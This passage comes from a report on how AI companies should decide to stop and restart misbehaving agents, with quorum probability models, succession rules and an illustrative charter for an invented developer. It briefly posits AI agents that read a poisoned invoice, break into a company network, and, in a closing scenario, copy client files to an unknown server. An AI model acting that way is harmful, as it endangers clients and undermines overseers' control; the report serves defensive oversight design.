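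Anthropic's post does not identify who approved any of these steps. OpenAI says more about oversight but does not identify an approver either. Soon after the July attack, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body, on the new controls and their effects. Its technical report adds that the repairs went through its established safety governance. The briefings do not show that the committee could have refused a restart, and press accounts of the October resumption do not name an approver.

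### Vetoes, independent members and majorities

Requiring several approvers brings different knowledge to a restart decision and prevents one executive from forcing it through. But the approvers can fail to agree, or each can assume that someone else has checked the evidence. Making each approver sign off on a specific question helps prevent that assumption. For example, if a payment agent reads the same poisoned invoice again after a restart, the company can see who confirmed that the invoice queue was safe.

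Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its published constitution requires nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council to approve emergency action, which can include changing the network's software immediately. Any four members can therefore block such action. The constitution also aims to let no more than three members be linked to the same organisation, so that no organisation can veto a decision by itself. After an emergency, the council must explain publicly what it did and why.

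The nine-vote threshold applies whether the council wants to halt something or repair it. Such a high bar is reasonable because the council can install almost any software, and a bad change could cost users their money. The bar suits an AI company's decision to restart a widely used model better than its decision to pause one agent. A company should also copy the idea behind the limit of three, because five approvers who report to the same executive may not decide independently.

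Suppose the restart group for the payment agent consists of the heads of finance, product, infrastructure and security, plus an independent member. Under a simple majority, finance, product and infrastructure could restart the agent over the objections of security and the independent member. All three may be losing money or time while the agent is down. A majority rule rarely leads to deadlock, but here it gives control to the people under the most pressure to resume.

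Giving every member a veto would prevent the group from overruling the head of security. It would also let the head of product keep the agent offline because of an unrelated quarrel with finance. Giving only the head of security a veto creates fewer opportunities for deadlock, but everyone then knows whom they have to persuade, and the other members may stop examining the evidence themselves.

Requiring a majority that includes the independent member is the best of these arrangements for most restarts. It gives that member a veto, but they have less to gain from either outcome. The independent member should not report to the halted team, have a bonus that depends on that team's work, or be the person who ordered the stop. A reviewer from outside the company is more independent but may take days to understand the system, so outside review makes more sense for a powerful model than for a payment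 agent.

Reviewers can lose their independence over time. A reviewer who depends on executives for reappointment may learn to approve whatever the executives want, and a team may look for the most lenient reviewer. The board could appoint several qualified reviewers for fixed terms and assign them by rota before the next incident. It should also read their approvals and refusals from time to time, since a reviewer who has never asked for more evidence may not be examining requests closely.

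If the group cannot agree within 24 hours, the system should stay down while the interim service continues. Each objector must write down what evidence would change their mind, and the others must provide it or explain why they can't. The dispute then goes to a decision-maker named in advance who runs neither the halted work nor the investigation, such as the chair of a board safety committee. The chair may approve a limited restart with reversible actions and an end date, but expanding it still requires the original quorum, including the independent member. If the outage endangers people and no substitute is adequate, the deadline for agreement should be one hour instead of 24.

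## How to choose the size of the quorum

The best number of approvers depends on how often people answer in time, how well they judge an alert and how bad each kind of mistake is. A simple probability model combines all three. Some of its results are hard to guess, because under an ordinary quorum an approver who never answers has the same effect as one who votes no.

### Counting missed and false stops

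Suppose a company names n people who may vote to stop its payment agent. The company reaches each of them in time with probability r. A person it reaches votes to stop with probability p if the incident is real and q if the alert is a false alarm. Each person therefore casts a vote to stop with probability rp in a real incident and rq in a false alarm. If people answer and judge independently, the number of votes follows a binomial distribution (Bin), like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that at least k votes arrive and the agent stops is:

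- in a real incident, P(Bin(n, rp) ≥ k)
- in a false alarm, P(Bin(n, rq) ≥ k)

The missed-stop rate is one minus the first probability, and the false-stop rate is the second. Each probability is the sum of (n choose j) × v^j × (1 − v)^(n − j) for every j from k to n, where v is rp for the first and rq for the second.

The model comes from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studied how organisations combine the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one person's approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees that accept a project if at least k of n members approve. If we replace accepting a project with stopping the agent, a hierarchy is an n-of-n rule and a polyarchy is a 1-of-n rule.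 Members always vote in both papers, so we add the factor r to account for people who may be asleep or on a flight.

The table uses illustrative values of r = 0.8, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. A company would need to estimate its own from drills and past alerts.

| Rule for stopping | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| 1-of-5 | 0.2% | 34.1% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.4% | 5.4% |
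| 3-of-5 | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| 4-of-5 | 43.0% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-5 | 80.7% | Almost none |

The named officer misses 28 per cent of real incidents, mostly because the company can't reach her in 20 per cent of them. Critch and Krueger left open whether a shutdown should need every overseer's consent or only one's. With these inputs, a company that required all five people to consent would miss four in five real incidents, even though each person judges nine out of ten correctly.

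A voting rule that works for machines can fail for people because people are sometimes absent. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) notes that safety engineers often use two-out-of-three voting to balance false alarms against missed ones. In this model, a 2-of-3 rule misses 2.8 per cent of real incidents if all three voters always answer. If each voter answers only 80 per cent of the time, the rule misses 19 per cent.

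A larger group can reduce both errors if k rises with it. A 3-of-8 rule misses 0.8 per cent of real incidents and stops the agent in 2.1 per cent of false alarms. Both rates are lower than with a 2-of-5 rule, but every alert wakes three more people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes the same trade-off in later work by Christensen and Knudsen, where intermediate structures balance the errors better than a pure hierarchy or polyarchy but need more decision-makers.

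### Adding the cost of each mistake

Let s be the share of alerts that are real, and let M be the cost of a missed stop measured in false stops. The average cost of an alert is then

s × M × (missed-stop rate) + (1 − s) × (false-stop rate).

Suppose that 5 per cent of alerts are real. Moving from 2-of-5 to 1-of-5 lowers the missed-stop rate by 2.21 percentage points but raises the false-stop rate by 28.66 points. The move is worthwhile if M exceeds (0.95 × 28.66) ÷ (0.05 × 2.21), or about 246. Of the three quorums, 2-of-5 is best if M is between about 8 and 246, and 3-of-5 is best if M is below about 8.

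M depends partly on how long each mistake lasts. In the earlier example, a misbehaving payment agent costs £200,000 an hour and a paused healthy one costs £5,000 an hour. If both mistakes last an hour, M is 40 and 2-of-5 is the better rule. If a missed stop lasts from midnight until eight in the morning and a mistaken pause still lasts an hour, M is 320 and 1-of-5 is better. The same agent may therefore need a smaller quorum at night, even before allowing for approvers who don't wake when called.

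A simple majority is rarely the right choice. Sah and Stiglitz showed that it is optimal if people make both kinds of error equally often and acting without a vote would, on average, produce neither a gain nor a loss. With 5 per cent of alerts real, the second condition holds only if M is 19. They also found that k should rise with committee size, n, but more slowly. A company that expands a 1-of-5 list to 1-of-7 raises its false-stop rate from 34 to 44 per cent.

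*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about groups that detect predators or diagnose disease. For a large group to become reliable, the required share of votes must lie between the chance that a member raises a false alarm and the chance that a member recognises a real danger. Here those chances are 0.08 and 0.72, so a majority works. But if the company reaches only half its people at night, the upper limit drops to 0.45. A majority rule would then miss 59 per cent of real incidents with five people and even more with fifty.

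*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that the two extremes, pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies, are usually suboptimal for organisations. Stopping an AI agent can be an exception, because failing to stop it when necessary may do hundreds of times as much harm as stopping it unnecessarily.

### Making silence count towards a stop

Under all of these rules, not responding helps to keep the agent running. A default-to-stop rule reverses this. Suppose the agent stops at a deadline unless at least three of the five people vote to continue. In a real incident, a person votes to continue only if the company reaches them and they misjudge the alert, which happens with probability r(1 − p), or 0.08. The agent therefore keeps running in only 0.5 per cent of real incidents. In a false alarm, each person votes to continue with probability r(1 − q), or 0.72, so the agent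 stops needlessly in 13.8 per cent of false alarms.

These are the error rates of the 3-of-5 rule with the two columns swapped. The swap is exact because the inputs make both kinds of misjudgement equally likely, but the improvement in missed stops does not depend on this. Requiring three votes to stop and requiring three votes to continue differ only in how they treat missing votes. If all five people always answered, the two rules would be the same, with an error rate of about 0.9 per cent in each direction.

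The next table gives the average cost of 100 alerts, again measured in false stops and with 5 per cent of alerts real.

| Rule | M = 40 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 to stop | 32.7 | 33.2 | 41.0 |
| 2-of-5 to stop | 9.9 | 17.1 | 124.4 |
| 3-of-5 to stop | 28.0 | 69.3 | 688.7 |
| Stop unless 3-of-5 vote to continue | 14.0 | 15.3 | 35.7 |

The reversed rule costs less than the other three whenever M is between about 82 and 1,377. It is also a safer choice if the company's estimate of M is wrong. Choosing 2-of-5 because M seems to be 100 is expensive if M is really 1,000, whereas the reversed rule costs the least of the four at both values.

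*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* calls it conservative to take no action until a quorum agrees. Waiting is conservative when the decision is whether to restart a system, but not when the decision is whether to stop one.

The reversed rule is still a poor choice for a company whose people seldom answer. If r falls to 0.5, the rule misses only 0.1 per cent of real incidents but stops the agent in 59 per cent of false alarms. Staff who repeatedly find the agent down will probably ask for a longer deadline or a higher alert threshold, and either change could cause the company to miss more real incidents again.

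### Harm while people reply

So far the model has counted only the final decision, but a misbehaving agent does damage until the decision arrives. If reply times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of m minutes, the average wait for the k-th of n replies is

m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)).

If five people each take an average of ten minutes to reply, the first reply arrives after 2 minutes on average, the second after 4.5 and the third after about 7.8. At £200,000 an hour, those waits cost roughly £6,700, £15,000 and £26,000. The fifth reply takes almost 23 minutes, which is another argument against requiring unanimity.

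The company should contact all the approvers at once. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy has the longest delays because each level waits for the one below. If three people must all approve and each takes ten minutes on average, passing the request up a chain takes 30 minutes, while asking them all at once takes about 18 minutes.

Reply times also determine r. The chance that someone answers within T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/10), which is 39 per cent after 5 minutes, 80 per cent after about 16 and 95 per cent after 30. The value of 0.8 in the tables therefore implies a deadline of about 16 minutes. If a company shortens the deadline to 5 minutes, r falls to 0.39 and the error rates in the tables no longer apply.

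This delay can cancel the advantage of the reversed rule. In the night-time case where M is 320, mistakes cost about £1,760 per alert under 1-of-5 and £1,020 under the reversed rule. But each minute of a real incident costs £3,333, or an average of £167 per alert, because only one alert in twenty is real. Under 1-of-5, the first vote to stop a real incident arrives after about 2.3 minutes. Under the reversed rule, the company can act before the deadline once three people have voted to stop, since three votes to continue are then impossible. Even so, the agent runs for an average of 8.8 minutes. With these losses included, 1-of-5 costs about £2,140 per alert and the reversed rule about £2,480.

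Pausing the agent as soon as the alert arrives, and requiring three of five votes to resume, is cheaper than either, at about £1,710 per alert. The delay then costs money mainly in false alarms, when a healthy agent sits idle at £83 a minute. This is a further reason to let one responder or a monitor stop an agent but require a quorum to restart it. The company can leave an agent running during the vote if it does harm slowly or is very expensive to pause.

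A single vote to stop is also stronger evidence early in an incident than at the deadline. Before anyone else has had time to answer, one vote raises the chance that the alert is real from 5 to 32 per cent, because a reachable person is nine times as likely to vote to stop in a real incident as in a false alarm. If the deadline passes and none of the other four has voted to stop, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, because getting just one vote out of five is about 13 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real incident. So it can be right to stop the agent on one person's vote, and colleagues can be right to restart it 15 minutes later, unless the person who stopped it knows something the others don't.

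In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) derive a rule for when to stop waiting for votes that arrive at random before a deadline. The lead one side needs depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, and falls to zero at the deadline. They tested a simplified version on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on proposals for up to 28 days. With a 2 per cent error tolerance, the rule decided the median referendum on day 11, 15 days sooner than the existing mechanism, and reached a different result in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

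A company could borrow the idea and let a clear early lead settle the vote on a routine restart, but it shouldn't copy the thresholds. Bhatt and colleagues try to predict what the majority of voters want, while an incident team needs to know whether the agent is safe, and the majority may be wrong about that. They also assume that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. In an incident, the people who are sure may vote first, while others are still reading the logs.

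### How many deputies to name

If a role has d people in its order of succession, including the usual holder, and the company reaches each independently with probability 0.8, the role stays unfilled with probability 0.2^d. That is 20 per cent with one person, 4 per cent with two, 0.8 per cent with three and 0.16 per cent with four. Adding a second person lowers the probability by 16 percentage points, but adding a fourth lowers it by less than one, so three is a sensible length for most roles if the chances of reaching each person are roughly independent.

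Deputies can cover for an absent officer, but they don't make judgements more accurate. One named officer misses 28 per cent of real incidents. Adding two deputies lowers the rate to 10.7 per cent, but adding more can't bring it below 10 per cent, because whoever answers still misjudges one real incident in ten.

Adding deputies to a quorum can reduce missed stops with fewer extra false stops than lowering k, the number of votes required. Suppose each of the five seats in a 2-of-5 rule has one deputy, the company pages both people at once, and only the first to answer votes. The probability that each seat votes in time rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Missed stops fall from 2.4 to about 0.15 per cent, while false stops rise from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. A 1-of-5 rule without deputies would have slightly more missed stops and more than four times as many false stops. A company that worries about absent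 approvers should therefore consider adding deputies before it lowers k.

Calling deputies one at a time can delay the decision. If a responder gives each person ten minutes before trying the next, he calls the third only after 20 minutes, by which time the payment agent may have lost £67,000. Paging everyone at once avoids the delay but wakes more people, and the policy must then state whose vote counts if two people answer for the same seat.

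### When every channel fails together

The calculations so far treat each missed call as separate bad luck. A common-cause failure, such as a network outage or a broken paging service, can make everyone unreachable at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of this during a real incident, the missed-stop rate for 1-of-5 becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0017 = 0.052.

The rate rises from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent, about thirty times higher, and for 2-of-5 it rises from 2.4 to 7.3 per cent. Naming more people hardly helps, since even a list of fifty would leave the rate at 5 per cent. Similarly for deputies, a role with three people listed goes unfilled 5.8 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent, and adding names can't bring that below 5 per cent. Once a list has two or three people on it, the company would do better to spend its effort on a second, separate way of reaching them.

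Under the reversed rule, an outage stops the agent, because nobody can vote to continue. Missed stops stay below 0.5 per cent, but false stops rise from 13.8 to 18.1 per cent if outages are as common during false alarms as during real incidents. This protection depends on the timer and the shutdown mechanism still working when the messaging system fails.

Five per cent is only an example. The true figure may well be higher in real incidents than in false alarms, because an agent that has broken into the company's network could disrupt the chat service. A company that measures r during drills, when communications are working, may therefore overestimate how many people it can reach in a real incident.

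### When approvers make the same mistake

Approvers can also all answer and all be wrong. Suppose the five people look at one dashboard and always draw the same conclusion, which is right nine times in ten. The quorum then makes much less difference:

| Rule for stopping | Missed stops, separate judgements | Missed stops, one shared judgement | False stops, separate judgements | False stops, one shared judgement |
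|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 13.8% | 15.2% | 0.5% | 9.4% |

Sharing a judgement prevents many of the false stops that occur when any one of five people can act, but it removes most of the protection against a missed stop. It also raises the reversed rule's missed-stop rate from 0.5 to 9.4 per cent, because three people with the same wrong idea will all vote to continue. OpenAI's restart of 7 July would have carried the same risk even with a second approver.

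Deference to a senior colleague has the same effect. If the head of security posts her view first and everyone else follows it, the five votes reflect only one person's judgement. Even if the group shares a single judgement in only half of alerts, the missed-stop rate for a 2-of-5 quorum rises from 2.4 to 6.5 per cent.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the committee model to voters whose errors go together. They proved that every k-of-n rule for a fixed group behaves like a single voter as the correlation approaches 1. With any positive correlation, even an infinitely large majority keeps making mistakes. If each voter is right with probability p in either state and the correlation between their underlying judgements is ρ, the remaining error rate is

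Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 4.9 per cent. Five independent voters under majority rule would be wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time, so five people with separate sources of information can be better than any number who share one.

Li and Hai measured these correlations in 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. Openly available models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking a majority of three such answers hardly improved the results. A company that lets AI monitors vote therefore gains little protection by asking the same monitor three times.

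They then chose k for committees of these models and tested the choices on cases they had held back. Choosing k according to the loss each error causes, rather than always using a majority, reduced average losses by about 13 per cent. Taking the correlations into account as well brought the total reduction to almost 16 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the first, simpler step, which a company can take with rough estimates of M and s.

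Useful evidence about human approvers comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it. Either nurse can stop the dose, much as either approver can stop a restart under a 2-of-2 rule. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one check to 2.12 with two. If the second nurse had caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, as independent approvers do in the model, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

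Other studies have had mixed results on whether a second check helps. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency detected more errors than single nurses but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed thirteen studies, and only one of the three good ones linked double-checking to fewer errors. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) found in a randomised simulation that a separate second check helped experienced nurses but not those early in their careers. The separate check added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The paper also raises the problem of social loafing, in which people try less hard because they are working in a pair.

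The most likely explanation for the weak results is that most second checks aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90 per cent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had influenced the second, and those checks didn't significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this happens on children's wards. The rules required two signatures, but nurses lacked the time and staff for two separate checks, and some saw no point in rechecking a dose that had been right for three shifts. They satisfied the rule with a check that the researchers call "performative at best".

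A responder who reads "looks fine to me, can you approve?" is in much the same position as the second nurse, although incident responders differ from nurses in many ways and these studies don't give a value for p or ρ at an AI company. A company can make its approvers' judgements more independent by having each submit a vote and a reason before seeing anyone else's, and by keeping the most senior person's vote hidden until the end. It can also ask one approver to start from the agent's logs and another from the bank's records, so that a gap in either source doesn't mislead them both. If there is no time for separate checks, the company should assume that a second signature adds little accuracy and decide whether it is worth the delay.

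## How to name deputies and transfer authority

An approver who doesn't answer counts as a vote against a stop, so a company needs to decide in advance who replaces her, when, and with which powers. In *From Crisis to Control*, Neilon (2024) argued that tools for restricting a model work best with "clear owners and decision-makers". Neilon also found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time lacked detailed plans for incidents after a model's release.

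American disaster and nuclear planners have written such rules in much more detail. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) advises organisations of every kind on keeping essential work going in a disaster. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* makes much of the same advice mandatory for federal agencies. Regulators judge nuclear plants' emergency plans against NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019), better known as NUREG-0654.

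### Roles, deputies and powers

A company should start by listing positions instead of names. FEMA defines an order of succession this way, so it stays valid when somebody resigns. A separate roster gives the current names and phone numbers. FEMA requires agencies to keep one and to get each person's signed acceptance of the duties. However, a new hire may inherit a deputy's powers before learning how to revoke an AI agent's credentials. FEMA therefore ties some delegations to specific people who have the necessary training.

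The next step is to rank at least two deputies for each role. FEMA's binding rules require three possible successors, but a third in the same building adds little, as the earlier calculation showed. FEMA's recommendation that one successor work far from the rest is more useful. Staff in an office eight time zones away are also awake when staff at the main office are asleep.

The company then writes down what each deputy may do. FEMA says this delegation should also list any exceptions and state whether the deputy may pass the authority on. For example, a deputy head of security might be allowed to pause any agent immediately but to vote on a restart only after the head has been unreachable for an hour.

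Some duties should stay with whoever holds the role. The 1980 edition of NUREG-0654 required each nuclear plant to establish a line of succession for its emergency coordinator and to specify which duties the coordinator may not delegate. These included deciding whether to notify outside authorities and whether to recommend protective measures to them, such as evacuation. A deputy who succeeds the coordinator takes on these duties, but a coordinator who is still in charge can't delegate them. FEMA (2019) says the latest revision refocused the criteria on the capabilities essential to each planning standard, so the older wording is best read as a model. An AI developer could apply the same principle to the decision to warn organisations whose systems its agents have entered.

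### When authority passes and when it returns

A tired responder needs a definition of "unavailable" that requires no judgement. Under one workable rule, a role holder is unavailable if she has not acknowledged two pages and two phone calls by a deadline. Acknowledging means joining the incident channel and taking up the role, so a text saying "will look when I land" does not count. The attempts should use different communication methods, because a paging outage would otherwise make everyone look absent. FEMA recommends planning four methods in a fixed order, from the usual one to a slow last resort such as a mobile radio.

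If the deadline is short, authority will often pass to a deputy when the holder is merely slow to reply. With the reply times assumed earlier, the holder would miss a five-minute deadline 61 per cent of the time. This does little harm if the deputy can only stop things, but it could do a lot if the deputy can restart them. Five or ten minutes is reasonable for directing a response, and an hour for a vote to restart. A vote to stop needs no waiting period if the company pages the holder and deputies together. An AI company should copy FEMA's structure but not its timings, because FEMA gives agencies up to 12 hours to account for their emergency staff.

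The deputy announces the transfer in the incident channel and the log, giving the role, the time and the failed attempts to reach its holder. Someone other than the deputy should make and record those attempts, because the deputy gains power if they fail. Engineers need a copy of the list of deputies that an intruder cannot alter. FEMA treats orders of succession as essential records and suggests keeping printed copies, which is sensible when a company's own AI agents may be inside its network.

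The deputy should keep authority until the returning decision-maker has read the log and heard a briefing, because she may know nothing about what happened while she was away. Both people then post the time she takes over. If she stays away, the deputy's authority should end after a fixed period, such as 24 hours, unless the board extends it.

### Handing over command

Fire services, police and the US Coast Guard hand over command under the Incident Command System, a standard way to organise a response by several agencies. The *Elected Official Guide to Emergency Preparedness* from H-GAC, the regional council for the Houston–Galveston area, states the system's basic premise that one person at the top is responsible until they delegate the authority to someone else. A more senior officer doesn't take command just by arriving.

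The incoming commander assesses the situation with the outgoing one, face to face if possible. The outgoing commander explains what has happened, what the team is trying to achieve and who is doing what. They agree on a time for the transfer and announce it to everyone involved. The outgoing commander often stays on in another job, which keeps their knowledge available. For an AI incident, the briefing should also cover which agents are stopped, which credentials still work, where other copies of the model are running and which deadlines are approaching.

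Nuclear planners use the same principle while a replacement is on the way. The public-comment draft of NRC's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2* gives a plant's shift manager overall command "until relieved". An emergency coordinator should take over within 60 minutes of an alert. If the coordinator is delayed, the shift manager remains in charge, so the plant always has a commander.

The shift manager also supervises radiation protection until a specialist arrives. A lone responder at an AI company will also start with several jobs and should hand them over one at a time. The draft allows one person to hold several jobs only if that person could still do each of them in any credible accident. By that test, a responder who has to contain an agent and answer calls from fifty customers needs a second person on shift.

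### Cases that a deadline does not settle

A role holder who can be reached may still be the wrong person to decide. If she has a conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the halted product, she should pass her restart vote to her deputy but keep the right to order a stop. If the logs contain signs that she used her account to help the agent, two people from different teams, neither of them next in line for her role, should be able to suspend all her powers for 24 hours. A mistaken suspension does the company little harm, because other people can still stop the system and her deputy can vote. Coercion is harder to detect. Approvers can agree on a harmless-sounding phrase that means they are being forced, and a colleague can confirm each restart vote by calling back on a second channel.

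While two people claim the same role, either should be able to stop a system, but neither should be able to restart one, delete anything or change the list. The person recorded in the log as the holder keeps the role until an arbiter named in advance, such as the chair of a board safety committee, decides otherwise.

Careless paperwork can start such a dispute. *Relationship Among Statutory and Regulatory Authorities Upon Vacancy of the Office* (2020), a chart from a federal lawsuit, shows that the US Department of Homeland Security had two rules for replacing its secretary. One applied if the secretary died, resigned or could not do the job, and the other if the secretary was unavailable during a disaster. Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen revised the succession rules in April 2019 as she was leaving, and Kevin McAleenan took over. In August 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits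 the government for Congress, concluded that she had changed the order of succession only for disasters, so McAleenan was the wrong successor. It found that his later changes to the order were therefore invalid, as was the claim of the acting secretary who followed him. The department rejected these findings.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give this same office the power to halt a model, and a developer might well challenge an order from an acting secretary whose position was in doubt. A company can avoid the problem by using one succession list for every kind of absence and barring anyone serving in an acting role from changing it.

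In a small company, the head of infrastructure may be the obvious deputy for the head of security. If both have seats in the restart group and the head of infrastructure casts both votes, he needs only the independent member's support to reach three votes out of five, so two people could approve a restart that was meant to need three. Each person should have one vote, and the second seat should pass to the next deputy or stay empty without lowering the number of votes required. The independent member's deputies must be as independent as she is, or a team could seek a more lenient review by waiting until she is away.

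An absent approver may return and disagree with her deputy's decisions. Those he made within his powers should stand, or nobody could rely on his vote. If he voted for a stop, she can't cancel it alone, because cancelling a stop is a restart. If he voted for a restart, she can order a new stop like anyone else with that authority. A second stop should require either new evidence or a colleague's agreement, so that she can't block every restart this way.

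A power cut, or an AI agent that has taken over the office network, can leave a decision-maker and both deputies unreachable at once. FEMA's remedy is devolution, in which staff at another site take over authority and responsibility, using different equipment and systems. It can begin on leaders' orders or because no leader is available. FEMA recommends training the second site beforehand and planning how control will return. An organisation may also transfer only some of its functions, so an AI company could let a distant office stop systems but not restart them.

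A second office does not help if an executive orders all staff to leave a dangerous system running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that response plans account for outside companies that influence a model, including its suppliers of computing power. A contract could require a cloud provider to suspend an agent's servers when two named directors ask, or when the developer stops answering during a severe alert, but give the provider no authority to restart them.

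### OpenAI's two interim chief executives

OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 shows that a company can appoint a substitute quickly and still leave people unsure whom to follow. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Sunday night, the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

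The board had the formal power to fill the vacancy and did so at once. But it was choosing substitutes while employees and investors disputed the dismissal, and its first choice soon sided with the man she had replaced. If an alert that weekend had required the chief executive's decision, staff would have had good reason to ask whose instructions to follow. The letter also shows that a single event could remove everyone in a line of succession made up entirely of employees.

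The crisis provides little evidence about how well deputies stop AI systems, because it was a dispute over who should run the company rather than a technical incident. Altman was available and wanted his job back, and a list of deputies would not have persuaded employees that the board was right to dismiss him. The case does support keeping the authority to stop AI systems independent of the chief executive. A responder with her own written authority could have paused an agent that weekend whether Altman, Murati or Shear was in charge.

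### Automatic succession or confirmation by the board

If a deputy takes over as soon as a deadline passes, everyone can tell who is in charge. Requiring the board to confirm the deputy first could leave a misbehaving agent running for hours while the company waits for directors to wake up.

But when succession is automatic, someone can gain authority by making the holder look absent. A deputy who wants a product back online could raise an alarm while the head of security is on a flight, change her number in the paging system or accuse her of misconduct. An outsider who controls the deputy's account could flood the head of security's phone with calls. The temptation depends on what the deputy would gain. If he can already pause an agent as a responder, he gains nothing by taking over that right, but he might scheme to get a vote on restarting it.

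A board can remove most of the delay by confirming the list of deputies in advance, perhaps twice a year. Listed deputies then take over automatically to order stops and direct the response. They must wait an hour before voting on a restart, which also needs the independent member's consent. Only the board can approve deleting evidence, changing the list, or extending an acting role beyond 24 hours. A deputy and an independent member could still collude to defeat these rules, so someone outside both their teams should review the record of missed calls after each transfer.

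The federal government also combines the two methods. FEMA requires agencies to have someone ready to act as head until the president or another authority appoints a replacement, and the Vacancies Reform Act limits how long acting officials may serve in senior posts.

### A model charter

Larkmere is an invented AI developer with its main office in London and a smaller one in Vancouver, where it is 6 p.m. when it is 2 a.m. in London. Its charter fits on one page.

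| Role and usual holder | Deputies, in order | Powers | When a deputy takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder: duty security engineer | Duty infrastructure engineer; duty engineer in Vancouver | Alone, may pause any agent, revoke its credentials or halt a training run | After 5 minutes |
| Incident commander: security operations manager | Infrastructure operations manager; Vancouver site manager | Directs the response; personally decides which outsiders to notify | After 10 minutes; the responder commands until someone accepts the role |
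| Withdrawal officers: chief technology officer and head of security | Each officer's second-in-command; their Vancouver counterpart | Together, may withdraw a model; one may act alone if nobody fills the other seat within 15 minutes | At once; the first to answer votes |
| Restart group: heads of finance, product, infrastructure and security, and an independent member | Each head's second-in-command, then their Vancouver counterpart; two reserve independent members | May approve a restart with three votes, including the independent member's | After 60 minutes |
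| Arbiter: chair of the board's safety committee | Two other outside directors | Settles who holds a role; may approve a limited restart after a deadlock | After 30 minutes |

1. A holder is unavailable if she has not acknowledged two pages and two calls by the time in the table. The responder or the paging service records the attempts, never the deputy who would take over.
2. Larkmere pages holders and deputies together. When the time is up, the highest-ranked deputy who has answered takes the role.
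3. A transfer begins when the deputy accepts it in the incident channel with a security key. It ends when the holder has heard a briefing and both have posted the time, or after 24 hours unless the board extends it.
4. Nobody casts two votes in one decision, and an empty seat does not lower the number of votes required.
5. Cancelling a stop counts as a restart.
6. In a dispute over a role, any claimant may stop a system, but none may restart one. No acting holder may delete weights or logs, or change this charter.
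7. Two people from different teams may suspend a holder for 24 hours if neither is next in line.
8. If London answers nothing for 15 minutes during a severe alert, Vancouver takes over the power to stop systems. If Vancouver is silent for another 15, the cloud provider suspends the agents concerned.

### One night under the charter

- 02:10: A monitor detects that a customer-service agent is copying a client's files to an unknown server. The monitor pauses the agent and pages the responder and her deputies.
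- 02:13: The responder acknowledges the page. She also commands the incident for now.
- 02:16: She finds the same copying at four other clients and revokes those agents' credentials. The model itself may be at fault, so she pages the people listed for command and withdrawal.
- 02:19: The infrastructure operations manager, who is first deputy for command, answers. The usual commander has until 02:26.
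- 02:22: The chief technology officer votes to withdraw the model. The head of security is on a flight.
- 02:26: The usual commander has missed two pages and two calls. Her deputy hears a briefing and accepts command at 02:29.
- 02:30: The head of security's second-in-command has read the log and votes to withdraw. Larkmere withdraws the model, a minute before the chief technology officer could have done so alone.
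- 02:40: The acting commander decides to notify the five clients. A colleague makes the calls.
- 03:05: The usual commander wakes up and thinks the withdrawal was excessive. She takes command back at 03:12, after a briefing, but has no power to restore the model.
- 03:20: The head of product asks for a restart before European clients open, and Larkmere pages the restart group.
- 04:20: The heads of product and infrastructure and the finance deputy vote to restart. A reserve has taken the independent member's seat and refuses because nobody knows the cause. The model stays down, and clients use an older one that Larkmere had checked in advance.

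The responder stopped the copying she knew about within six minutes, without anyone's approval. Clients she had not checked remained exposed for another 14 minutes, until the withdrawal. Larkmere could let one officer act alone after 10 minutes instead of 15, but that would lead to more mistaken withdrawals.

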